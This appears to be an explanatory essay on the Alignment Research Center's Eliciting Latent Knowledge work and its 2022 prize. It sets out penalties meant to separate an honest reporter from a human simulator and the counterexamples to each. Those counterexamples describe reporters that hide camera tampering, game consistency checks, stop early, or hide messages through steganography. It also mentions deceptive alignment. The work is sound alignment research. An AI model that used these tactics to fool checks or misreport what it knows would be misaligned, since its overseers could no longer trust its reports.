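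This is how a reporter could, as Christiano and colleagues put it, "make up" the structure that interpretability researchers are looking for. The risk comes mainly from automation, since nobody would write such an interpretation by hand and then mistake it for a discovery. A large network has too many parts for people to examine one by one, so researchers will want tools that search for interpretations and score them. Such a search returns whatever scores well, and an invented interpretation can score very well. Researchers who work by hand face a milder version of this risk, because they look for concepts they know and may stop when they find something that resembles one.

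### How complicated, and who decides

Christiano and colleagues reduce the matter to how complex interpretations will need to become and how researchers, or the tools they build, decide which ones are correct.

Complexity was already a practical problem in 2021. Even the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues reduced to look-up tables was too large for anyone to understand as a whole. For ELK, though, a researcher doesn't need to interpret the whole network. When people see a diamond on camera, their simple explanation is that the diamond is there and the camera is recording it. Christiano and colleagues want to separate that explanation from others that would produce the same picture, such as the data not coming from the camera or the camera pointing at a moving picture.

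They illustrate how little this requires with a man called Bob. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". People would say he knows the answer, although they have no idea how his brain stores it. If someone has hollowed out that part of his brain and installed a tiny machine that makes him say "Paris", that explanation is wrong. But suppose Alice asks for a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob says "7" because tiny machines influenced one of his neurons. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as an explanation, because people never had a better one. By the same reasoning, a researcher could leave most of a predictor's computation unexplained as long as she can tell whether the camera is recording the real diamond. Her task is then smaller, but it may not be simple, because "diamond" and "camera" may be among the concepts with a very complicated translation.

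Deciding which interpretation is correct is harder, because nobody has a precise account of what makes one correct. Intuitively, the predictor forecasts well because its internal model corresponds to things in the world, and a person's model predicts well for the same reason. A correct interpretation would combine the two correspondences, going from the predictor's model to the world and from the world to the person's concepts. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to specify this exactly.

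Some concepts may have no correct interpretation. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while their AI model attributes it to viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the model should probably answer that miasma was present, since something real causes the pattern that people use the word for. It should not give that answer if a terrorist poisoned all ten. In cases between these, the meaning of "miasma" is too vague to determine the right answer, so Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer about miasma against a method. Whether a diamond is in a room is a much clearer question, so an interpretation that gets it wrong has still failed, even without a general definition of correctness.

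Without a definition, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. One kind is consistency between interpretations of different parts of the network. If some neurons supposedly represent a thief leaving with the diamond, the neurons that supposedly represent the diamond's location should change at the same moment. But consistency alone won't expose a human simulator, because a person's reasoning also produces consistent stories. The other kind is structural evidence about how likely it is that an interpretation creates its concepts from scratch. This looks more promising, but it requires a way to measure how much the interpretation creates. The amount of work it does can't be that measure, since the correct translation may also take a lot of work.

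In a footnote to their two questions, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers are interested in different ones, such as what kinds of interpretations existing models need and how to search for explanations of what a network is doing. So the appendix isn't a verdict on interpretability research as a whole. Better search would do little by itself to help ARC, because if a correct interpretation and an invented one both fit everything a researcher can check, a faster search would only find both sooner. Studies of existing models could help much more. If they showed that everyday concepts have short translations, the invented interpretation would usually be longer, and a researcher could choose correctly by preferring the shorter one.

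### Why fine-tuning runs into the same problem

When the Alignment Research Center announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The direct translator and a correct interpretation of the predictor are both such maps, so Christiano and colleagues consider interpretability and fine-tuning "extremely closely related" as approaches to ELK.

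Suppose that researchers could write down all their checks as a procedure that takes an interpretation and returns a penalty. The penalty is low if the interpretation finds its concepts in the network and high if it invents them. Anyone training a reporter could then minimise:

error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. The two reporters fit perfect labels equally well, so training selects the direct translator because its penalty is lower. Conversely, a training objective that reliably selected the direct translator would provide a method for automated interpretability. The resulting reporter would be a correct interpretation of the predictor, at least for the questions it answers, even if people could not follow how the reporter worked.

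Christiano and colleagues draw the same connection in their story about the aliens' code. If people could quickly recognise the right match between the code and familiar things, they might be able to use that ability to define a loss function for a reporter. Nobody would need to carry out the whole recognition process, as long as it was described fully enough to show that a team could complete it with enough time.

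A natural objection is that people can often recognise a good explanation without being able to define one, so interpretability researchers might become very good at judging interpretations and still have no procedure to write down. Christiano and colleagues reply that people would then be left wondering whether a set of ad hoc methods will generalise to more powerful models. This is true, but people have the same doubt about much of what they know about neural networks and still learn useful things by experiment, so the reply is decisive only for someone who needs a guarantee that the methods will generalise.

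The appendix doesn't discuss a practical difference between the two approaches. When a check is part of the loss, training keeps changing the reporter until it passes, so training can exploit any flaw in the check. A researcher who applies the same check to a handful of interpretations is much less likely to be misled by its flaws, so an imperfect check is more useful to her than to someone training a reporter. Her advantage shrinks as her tools search through more candidates, because the search also selects for interpretations that exploit the check. Once interpretability is automated enough to handle a very large model, it may be close to fine-tuning again, as Christiano and colleagues suggest.

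### Whether the worst case is the right test

The argument shows only that interpretability isn't guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that it fails on any network that people have trained. They describe their disagreement with interpretability researchers as one about method. ARC wants strategies that recover a predictor's knowledge however the predictor works, while those researchers typically study how current systems structure their knowledge and try to extend that understanding as models improve.

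The report mentions interpretability among the reasons other people are optimistic. In its writers' experience, people who expect alignment to work out in practice tend to hold one of two views. Some think ELK will be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. A reporter trained on easy questions might answer hard ones honestly, or another method such as mechanistic interpretability might work, and ontology mismatch would never come up. Others think ELK will be a problem only for superintelligent systems. They would train weaker systems on tasks that people can check piece by piece, then use those systems to help find a more lasting solution. They might also use interpretability to reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but seeks power once deployed.

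ARC's argument is a stronger objection to the first view, which requires interpretability to work on systems far more capable than people. The second view requires it to work only on weaker systems, and only until those systems have helped find something better. Interpretability could still run into the same difficulty on the weaker systems. Christiano and colleagues believe that ELK and deceptive alignment both require a way to prefer an honest policy over a different one that achieves the same loss.

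Researchers at ARC had met nobody who thought ELK would be a real problem but was content to leave it unsolved. Leaving it unsolved would mean trusting AI systems to build a complicated factory in Tanzania without being able to find out whether it makes nanodrones that will try to kill everyone.

How much the worst case matters in practice depends partly on how large a network can get before a method fails. Christiano and colleagues allow that methods may keep working at larger sizes in real networks than in their simplified ones. In what they call a caricature, a method works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than a billion parameters. The same method might work on a realistic, messy network with up to a trillion, because most of those parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. For someone who holds the second view, that thousandfold difference could provide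 all the time they need. Christiano and colleagues still think the messiness of real networks will, if anything, make it harder to train an honest reporter.

One could rank methods by how much each reduces the chance of disaster, and look for those that help in cases of medium difficulty, instead of rejecting every method that has a counterexample. A technique that correctly read the diamond's location from nine networks out of ten would be very valuable by this measure, but it would fail ARC's test. ARC defends the test mainly on the grounds that it fears methods will break down with little warning. Christiano and colleagues add that the models of 2021 were too weak for experiments on some of the problems they care about.

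Christiano and colleagues had heard from many machine-learning researchers that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and has too little connection to real risks. They share many of these concerns, but they reply that their game does provide feedback, because they work only with strategies and counterexamples that they believe they can make precise, and they count it as a failure when they try and can't. They also expect the work to be useful even if nobody finds a worst-case solution, because experimenters would know what to measure if they knew where the best strategies could fail.

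These are good reasons to do worst-case research, but the worst case isn't the right test for every use of interpretability. People who would let a system far beyond human ability act on an interpretability tool's output should use that test, since nobody could catch the tool's mistakes. The test is too strict when the tool is an additional check on a system that people already monitor in other ways.

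Christiano and colleagues relax their own standard when they describe what they would do if someone gave them a powerful AI system with unrealistically little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters and treat an action as a problem if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and then fails is most likely doing something like simulating a human, so when reporters disagree, the researchers would trust the one that gives an alarming answer a person would not have given. This reasoning fails if any of the reporters were trained to give alarming answers, or to differ from the others for variety. A reading from an interpretability tool could be added to the group on the same terms, without a guarantee that it is correct. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that these measures would work in practice for ontology identification and other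 straightforward cases of ELK, but they expected them almost certainly to fail for models large enough to do learned optimization.

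## The report's attempts to pick out an honest reporter by its internal computation

If researchers could define the checks that separate a correct interpretation from an invented one, they could use those checks to train a reporter. Christiano and colleagues try five penalties, each based on how the reporter computes its answers. The penalty has to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator because both fit the labelled answers.

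Training minimises the answer loss (the error on the labelled questions) plus a penalty multiplied by a weight λ. With perfect labels, training selects whichever reporter has the lower penalty, however small λ is.

The size of λ starts to matter when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose the mistakes lower the human simulator's answer loss by δ relative to the direct translator's. The direct translator then has the lower total only if:

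λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty) > δ

A larger λ allows for more mistakes, but if λ is too large, training would select a reporter that answers "yes" to everything. Such a reporter is short and fast, so its penalty would be very low.

None of the five penalties works in the worst case. However, they differ a good deal in how hard they are to defeat.

### Short reporters and fast reporters

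The simplest idea is to penalise the reporter's complexity, roughly the amount of information needed to specify it. Common training techniques already do something like this. Weight decay pushes a network's parameters towards zero, and early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every detail. The report's sample code penalises the sum of the squared parameters, but the report predicts that essentially every version will have the same weakness.

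The direct translator looks simpler than the human simulator at first, as it did for small patterns in the Game of Life. It only has to define human concepts in terms of the predictor's nodes, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how those concepts relate. Researchers could widen this gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. A direct translator would then need only a few definitions, but a human simulator would still need most of the human model to answer any of those questions.

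The breaker replies that the human model stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the definitions may keep getting longer. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation is fairly easy if the predictor represents rigid bodies, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation might already be quite complex for the networks of 2021.

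The penalty stops working when the predictor is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 units for the human simulator, whatever the predictor's size, and 0.01 units per node in the predictor's Bayes net for the direct translator. Above 100,000 nodes, the direct translator is penalized more than the human simulator.

| Nodes in the predictor | Translator's penalty | Simulator's penalty | Training selects |
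|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Either |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Human simulator |

The penalty selects the direct translator only when the predictor has fewer than 100,000 nodes. Changing λ doesn't move this threshold, because λ multiplies both penalties. If narrower questions reduce the translator's computation to 0.001 units per node, the threshold rises to a million nodes, but a large enough predictor will still exceed it.

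The threshold can also fall if the human simulator reuses part of the predictor. A predictor that forecasts footage of people already contains a good model of how people behave, so the simulator might not have to describe human reasoning from scratch. If the simulator then needed only 100 units, the original threshold would drop to 10,000 nodes. The report mostly ignores this possibility because a method that only prevented reuse would still leave a simulator that models people on its own.

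The second penalty is on computation time. To answer even one question, the human simulator must run inference through the human Bayes net, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The table applies here too if its units stand for time. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, for example, the translator might have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question, which would be slow even if reading each one took very little time.

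But the simulator's running time may not be constant. To match the labels of an operator who knows her own tricks, it has to infer what caused the footage as well as it can. The predictor has already done similar work, and the direct translator can reuse the results. Suppose that larger predictors are used in situations that are harder to work out, so that the simulator needs another 0.02 units of time per node. For a predictor with n nodes, the simulator would then take 1,000 + 0.02n units and the direct translator 0.01n, so the translator would be faster at any size.

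Whether this happens depends on the training questions. If they require only easy inferences, the amount of computation the simulator needs stays constant and the threshold returns. Making the questions as hard as possible doesn't help either, because the predictor can't answer a question that is as hard as decrypting a message. The direct translator then has nothing to look up, and both reporters fail.

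The builder therefore needs questions that take a lot of computation to answer from the footage but that the predictor has already answered. The simulator must also have no other way to save as much time. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and they considered this counterexample much more hopeful for the builder than the earlier ones, but they had no good recipe for producing the data. In practice they would have asked highly skilled people to devise cases that are easy for someone who knows what really happened.

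### Reporters that read the end of the computation

A predictor may compute that a robber takes the diamond long before it computes the last frame of the footage. The direct translator can use the earlier result, but the human simulator needs the footage, which is "downstream" of everything else in the predictor's computation. This suggests letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and penalizing it for all the computation that went into them.

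A reporter could avoid this penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and recomputing the rest itself, so the reporter's own computation must be penalized too. The appendix gives a version that needs only one penalty. In that version, the predictor builds its description of the world step by step from random numbers. The reporter receives only these numbers, the earlier footage and the actions, and must recompute anything else it uses. Later results take longer to recompute because they depend on earlier ones.

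The penalty works well when evidence of a theft appears after the theft. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because a viewer's answer depends on that.

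The breaker counters the penalty by describing a reporter that answers early. If the predictor is so large that computing one more node takes a lot of time, the reporter can save time by looking early for an argument that settles the answer, perhaps with a coarser and faster model. An honest reporter would answer "yes" once it found a good argument that the diamond will be in the room. A bad reporter could answer "yes" once it found either that or a good argument that people will believe the diamond is in the room. Truth and belief coincide on the labelled cases, so this extra rule doesn't reduce accuracy there. If the rule ever saves time in training, the penalty favours the bad reporter.

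Suppose a very competent robber will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected, so he first tampers with the camera to make it show the diamond whatever happens. When he has finished tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether he will go through with the theft, but it is already clear that no viewer will learn of one. The bad reporter stops computing at that point and answers that the diamond is safe.

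The penalty therefore favours honesty only when the predictor can determine the truth before it can determine what people will believe. Tampering with the camera before the robbery reverses that order. This is a serious weakness in the vault example, where the robber may be the security system itself. If the owner rejected every plan that this reporter flagged, the search could still return plans that tamper with the camera early, because the reporter misses those.

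The bad reporter in this story is still partly useful, because one of its two rules looks for evidence about the diamond itself, which requires some knowledge of how the predictor represents diamonds. The penalty has forced training to find part of a translation, although it has also produced a rule that overrides that part.

### Reporters that work with any predictor

A direct translator depends on the internal details of one particular predictor. To determine whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have equal values. If someone rearranged the nodes, the translator's answers would become nonsense. A human simulator depends only on where the predictor represents the footage and the actions, so it would work equally well with many different predictors.

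The fourth penalty is based on this difference, and is roughly the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with. Here, working well means that the reporter's answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted footage. Nobody can count all these predictors, so Christiano and colleagues estimate how simple a predictor could be and still work with the reporter. For each predictor p, let L(p) be the size of p plus a charge for any implausible answers the reporter gives when it reads p. The penalty is then:

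L(actual predictor) − lowest L(p) that a search can find + size of the reporter

The justification for this formula is that a direct translator's parameters could also help specify the predictor, just as a dictionary that translates an unknown language into a known one contains a lot of information about the unknown language. The predictor and the translator together might then need fewer parameters than the predictor and a human simulator, even if the translator is larger than the simulator.

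Another invented example shows when this helps. The direct translator has a size of 3,000 and the human simulator a size of 1,000, so a plain complexity penalty would select the simulator. In the best case for the translator, no predictor simpler than the actual one works with it, so the difference between the two L terms is zero and the translator's penalty is 3,000. The simulator works with almost anything, including a predictor of nearly zero size, so its penalty is its own size plus the full size of the actual predictor.

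| Reporter | Penalty if the predictor's size is 4,000 | Penalty if the predictor's size is 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Human simulator | 5,000 | 1,800 |

The penalty selects the direct translator for the large predictor but can't for the small one, because there it counts at most 800 against the simulator, and the translator is larger by 2,000.

The report's own counterexample leads to the same limit. A bad reporter could memorise what the predictor should look like and check one randomly chosen detail before each answer. It would answer nonsensically if the detail was wrong and simulate a human otherwise. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it avoids the extra penalty. The description of the predictor that it has to store is short if the predictor is simple.

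A predictor that applies a few rules over and over, like the one in the Game of Life, can have a short description and still have an enormous number of nodes. The complexity and computation penalties fail when the predictor has too many nodes, and this one fails when the predictor's description is too short, so all three can fail on a large but regular predictor.

A realistic predictor can't be that short, because it also needs a lot of information about people. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this rescues the penalty. A human simulator contains an account of how people answer questions, so it helps to specify the human part of the predictor about as well as a direct translator does. Any advantage for the translator would have to come from the rest of the predictor, which may still be simple. They did not consider the question completely settled, and they saw significant promise in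 the penalty for what seemed to be the typical case, where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes entries to its 2022 contest that extended both this penalty and the one on downstream variables.

### Answers that don't fit together

The fifth penalty applies to inconsistencies among a reporter's answers, which a person might notice when comparing many answers even if she finds each one plausible. Suppose two plans lead to almost the same actions and the same footage, but the tampering is obvious in one and slightly better hidden in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it may be reporting what people could detect.

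A human simulator seems vulnerable to this because it considers each input separately and gives the most convincing answer it can. To pass checks across inputs, it would have to keep its answers consistent over a vast number of possible combinations, without knowing which ones would come up. A similar effect occurs in interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who can't communicate must agree in advance on answers that fit together whatever each of them is asked. In general, that can be intractable even with exponential time. Telling the truth is therefore the best strategy for a much wider class of problems with two provers than with one.

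In the report's main example, over a certain range of inputs, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing appears to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. Some action sequences have a property X that seems innocuous, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and assigns tampering a 49% probability given X. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

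Given X, the predictor expects the diamond to look safe 50% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%. It treats the two as independent, so it reports both in about 0.5% of cases.

The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in 50% of its cases too. It then reasons, as a person would, that either the vault stopped the robber or someone tampered with the camera, and that the two explanations are equally likely. It therefore reports tampering in about 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in another 25%. It hardly ever reports both, because either explanation is enough to account for the footage.

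| Reported, given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator's 0.5% in the third row should be about 0.25% over all cases. A person would give both events a probability of 0.5% once the diamond looks safe, but it looks safe only half the time. Either number is far below 6%, so the simulator's answers imply that tampering and a safe diamond tend to exclude each other, although nothing in the predictor's model makes them do so.

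To apply the check, a program would run the reporter on many inputs and count how often it gives each combination of answers. The real events might not be independent, for instance because the vault lacks the resources to do both. But the human simulator adds a negative correlation of its own when people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe, and a positive one when they overestimate it. The check would penalize whichever correlation one expects from a human simulator.

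A bad reporter can pass this check by starting with the human simulator's answers and adjusting them. It looks for a property of the current input that would make two of the answers suspiciously correlated, then changes some answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing the predicted footage. It repeats this for other properties.

This is easy with the numbers above. When the diamond looks safe, the reporter could answer "both" about 17.2% of the time and divide the remaining cases equally between tampering alone and a safe diamond alone. It would then report tampering in 29.3% of all cases and a safe diamond in 29.3%, including the 8.6% in which it reports both. Since 29.3% of 29.3% is about 8.6%, the suspicious correlation is gone. The reporter still says the diamond is safe in 29.3% of cases, although the predictor gives that a probability of only 1%.

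The reporter also has to adjust in the right direction, which depends on whether people underestimate or overestimate how often the diamond looks safe. Finding this direction could require running the predictor on many inputs with property X, which might take longer than honest translation if the predictor is huge. Christiano and colleagues describe a shortcut that uses a model of intermediate size. Suppose the human Bayes net has N nodes, the intermediate one has 2N and the predictor has 10¹² × N. The intermediate model is likely to expose real errors in the human one, and the reporter could run it many times using a tiny fraction of the predictor's compute.

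Such a reporter could even appear more consistent than the direct translator, because it can overcorrect. An ideal check would give honest answers the lowest possible penalty, but that seems difficult when the people who define the check have mistaken beliefs. The report leaves open whether this difficulty alone would rule out penalties based on consistency.

De Blanc's test for translating between ontologies has a related problem. It scores a translation by whether the two models' predictions match after each action. If the camera in state X has been tampered with so that everything looks like an ordinary state Y, translating X as Y scores perfectly, because what follows looks exactly as people would expect after Y. The correct translation, "a state in which the sensors look like Y", scores worse.

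There is also a more general reason to expect some false story to pass the consistency checks. Checks that excluded every false story would determine the truth on their own, but in practice people also use other standards to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. The argument that a reporter could find a false story with little computation is less secure. Christiano and colleagues called it very far from watertight and thought there might well be a consistency check that gives direct translation a large advantage in computation.

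### What the failed penalties could still contribute

Some of these counterexamples show only that honesty isn't the best policy for a reporter in training. The builder could still make progress if the best policy at least had to use a translation somewhere. For example, the reporter that stops early looks for evidence about the diamond and combines it with a shortcut about what people will believe. If researchers could separate the two, they could remove the shortcut and keep the translation.

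Researchers generally won't know the shortcuts in advance, so the report suggests finding them with imitative generalization, which searches for information that helps a person make better predictions. Here the person, with AI assistants, would try to score as well as possible on the penalised training objective. The search would look for the information that helps her most, which might include both the translation and the shortcuts. She would then use it to answer truthfully. This approach depends on a penalty strong enough to make a typical bad reporter learn to translate, and the report puts the chance of designing one below 50%. The information might also take more computation to find in a form that people can use.

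Consistency could also shorten the direct translator. If a predictor represents the world as quarks, a full definition of a diamond in those terms would be very long. It would be much shorter to specify only that a diamond is a certain kind of arrangement of quarks, that it is rare, hard and sparkly, and that it occurs in the earth's mantle. A search could then find an arrangement that fits these facts and the rest of what people know about diamonds. However, the search would have to exclude "whatever makes people think there is a diamond", which fits the facts equally well. A learning algorithm might discover how to exclude it, but it isn't clear that any suitable restriction exists.

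When a reader of its announcement asked why combining several penalties should help, the Alignment Research Center replied that most of the benefit comes from adding more kinds of reporter to the group that researchers would check for reports of tampering. Training another reporter may take little compute compared with training the predictor, so the group could be very large. The Center named a few ideas that might work better inside a single reporter, including compressing the predictor and checking consistency. But for most ideas, it hoped that at least one reporter in the group would be honest.

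### Reasons for consistency

At the end of 2021, ARC was probably most excited about an approach that looks at why a reporter passes the consistency checks. The direct translator and the human simulator may give identical answers, but those answers are consistent for quite different reasons. People have many beliefs about how facts are related, such as that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. A predictor that forecasts well must contain something that corresponds to this relationship, and the direct translator's answers fit the belief because they expose that structure. The human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent, and because the footage usually behaves as people expect.

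Christiano and colleagues think of a "reason" as a way to verify that a predictor and reporter together are probably consistent. The crudest reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and observing that the answers fit. There may be a shorter reason. For example, if one neuron represents the diamond's presence after ten minutes and another its presence after eleven, a large enough weight connecting them explains most of the relationship. Using this explanation may also require knowing what values the neurons typically take and verifying those values separately.

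They weren't sure this was the right idea of a reason. A reason might instead be a chain of small, local relationships that together explain a larger one. For example, one could show that two programs compute the same function by matching up their parts until the equality became obvious. Reasons might also concern conditional independence, where knowing one fact doesn't help you predict another once you know a third. Or they might pick out the relationships that hold for any input, rather than only for typical ones.

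Whichever idea is right, training would look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency. The penalty would then apply to both, and the report suggests three ways to do this.

The simplest proposal is to favour reporters whose consistency has a short explanation. The direct translator's consistency may follow from a few local facts about the predictor. An explanation of the human simulator's consistency must cover both why the footage has the right correlations and why inference from that footage leads to consistent answers, so it should be longer. But the direct translator's explanation may not be short if the translation is very complicated, so this proposal could have the same problem with scale as the complexity penalty.

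Another option is to favour reporters whose consistency comes from facts about the predictor rather than facts about the reporter. This is closest to the original intuition and would directly penalise a reporter that invents its story, but nobody had a definition that separated the two sources of consistency.

The last option treats the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the person and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models that refer to the same things. By Bayes' rule:

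odds of H given the reason = prior odds of H × P(reason if H is true) / P(reason for a random reporter)

Very few possible reporters are correct, so the prior odds are tiny. If they were one in a million, a reason would have to be well over a million times as likely under H as for a random reporter before anyone should trust the reporter. A great many independent relationships in the predictor that all match human beliefs might be evidence that strong. The human simulator's consistency would be very weak evidence once someone had noticed that its internal machinery searches for answers that fit human beliefs, because that machinery would produce consistent answers whether or not H were true.

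This approach has an advantage over the five penalties. They measure size, speed or consistency, which separate the two reporters only if the predictor and the training questions are suitable. The reason for a reporter's consistency would bear directly on the difference between the two. It might also be harder to evade. If a reporter passes the checks through some clever strategy, the reason for its consistency will often involve its reasoning about what the training process expects, which has little to do with the predictor.

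But the proposal was far less developed than the penalties it was meant to improve on. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't say exactly what reasons are or how to use them. They didn't explain how a program would find a reason inside a large network, or how to calculate the two probabilities in the last option. They lacked even a general definition of consistency, which would have to allow for human errors without becoming trivial and might not involve probabilities at all. They expected to run into many of the philosophical problems that alignment researchers had worked on for years, and hoped that the concrete task of telling two particular reporters apart would offer a new way to approach them. ARC made reasons central to its next plan in November 2022.

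Their first impression was that the hard part of ELK was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their ideas seemed to do this in the simplest cases. They no longer knew whether the problem had a fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical ones, and they thought nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental obstacle.

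This partly explains Christiano's optimism. He gave odds of about 50% for a worst-case solution and 25% for major progress within a year, though the report's other writers had different views. The report's hope for significant progress by the end of 2022 was broader than the outcome he gave 25%, because a clear understanding of why the problem is hard would also have counted.

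## The 2022 prize and the proposals that looked inside the model

The breaker found a counterexample to every penalty in the report, and in January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for better proposals. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, if it arrived by 15 February. An entry only had to force the breaker to assume something new about the predictor, not solve ELK. The $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

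ARC condensed its counterexamples into nine features that a predictor might have. Six restate the conditions under which the report's own penalties fail. The other three make tampering as hard to notice as possible: the predictor predicts tampering that looks innocent to people, no later action reveals it, and the steps that lead to it don't resemble those that lead to visible tampering.

The rules also encouraged entrants to work with the model's internals. ARC suspected that better data would not be enough, and that a solution would have to "open up the black box" with a loss term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

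In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky (2022) encouraged readers to take part. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), 25 people had sent in 30 distinct proposals by 14 January, and ARC awarded $70,000 for them. It would have given Karnofsky another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. The contest drew 197 proposals in all. In March, ARC announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

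ARC said it was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the entrants converged more than it had expected. It also warned against reading too much into who won, because many of its decisions were fuzzy, its standards shifted somewhat between the two halves of the contest, and some interesting ideas won no prize because they didn't handle the existing counterexamples. The winning proposals handled those counterexamples, but ARC then described a new one for each.

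### Which entries used the predictor's internals

An entry can be counted as interpretability if it selects or constrains the reporter using the predictor's internal state, and not labels alone. ARC grouped the entries into families that cover about 90% of the submissions, and the table applies this test to those families.

| Family of proposals | What it relies on | Uses the predictor's internals? |
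|---|---|---|
| Sensitive reporter | How answers change with the predictor's state | Yes |
| Reporter useful to a second AI | How well a second AI can guess the predictor's activations | Yes, in the most common version |
| Human model as a subroutine | Passing the predictor's state through the reporter | Yes |
| Reporter that reads little | Which activations the reporter needs | Yes |
| Compressed state | A shortened version of the predictor's state | Yes |
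| Continuous reporter | How close two internal states are | Yes |
| Causal interventions | The effects of editing the predictor's state | Yes |
| Sequence of reporters | Small steps from one predictor to the next | Partly |
| Reporter useless for predicting people | The reporter's own internals | No |
| Better labels, sensors, simulations and similar | Data and answers | No |

None of the seven families of proposals that pass involves inspecting the predictor's circuits to find out what they compute. ARC didn't publish every submission, so a few entrants may have proposed this. The seven families mostly base a penalty on measuring, shortening or reconstructing the predictor's internal state. The rules partly explain why. An entry had to work for any predictor, including one that nobody could understand, and the methods circuit researchers used in 2022 did not guarantee this.

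### Rewarding informative answers

If two futures produce identical footage but a thief takes the diamond in only one of them, the direct translator, unlike the human simulator, gives different answers for the two. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that a reporter's answers can depend on the predictor's state without depending on where the diamond is. The reporter can treat the predictor's activations as a random seed, a number from which a program generates arbitrary choices, and use it to pick one of the worlds that a viewer would consider possible. If a viewer would put the chance of theft at 5%, it claims a theft in an arbitrary 5% of such cases. Random choices take little compute, so this reporter remains simpler and faster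 than the direct translator wherever the ordinary human simulator is. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

The largest group of prizewinners, sixteen entries, tried to reward answers for being useful instead of merely varied. They added a second AI that uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, and the reporter is rewarded if its answers help. The task was usually to guess the predictor's activations, though some entrants had the second AI predict later observations or defend sensors. This approach deals with the random seed, at least when the second AI has limited computing power. Scrambled answers might in principle determine much about the activations, but the second AI could not unscramble them.

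A reporter can still help the second AI by hiding messages in its answers, which is called steganography. It might use "the diamond is safe" for one internal state and "the diamond's safe" for another. It might also use an arbitrary code to answer questions that people can't check. Honest answers are often a poor way to transmit information because they may be predictable. If the true answer to a question is "yes" 90% of the time, an honest answer conveys about 0.47 bits on average, while a reporter that is free to say "yes" or "no" equally often can convey a full bit.

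Entrants proposed two main remedies. One was to remove the freedom of phrasing, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers. The other was to require the answers to be consistent with each other, so that a reporter couldn't make up each one independently. ARC thought these could make hidden messages much harder to compute. Its counterexample was a world with details that the observations don't settle, such as events on the far side of the moon, which a reporter can choose freely without contradicting itself. Asking only relevant questions rules out questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is plausible, the footage leaves many relevant details unsettled, including whether the tampering took place. These entries won prizes because ARC accepted that its counterexample needed a substantial new assumption, that a reporter can efficiently encode messages in a consistent story.

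*ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, is a version that builds the second AI into the predictor. One part of the model forms a picture of the world and answers questions about it. The other part asks those questions and must forecast the video from the answers, which limit the information it gets. A human simulator would pass on only what a viewer would believe, so the forecast would be worse in any situation that takes superhuman understanding to predict. The direct translator would pass on everything in the model's picture that human concepts can express. Examples labelled by people would keep the questions and answers close to ordinary language.

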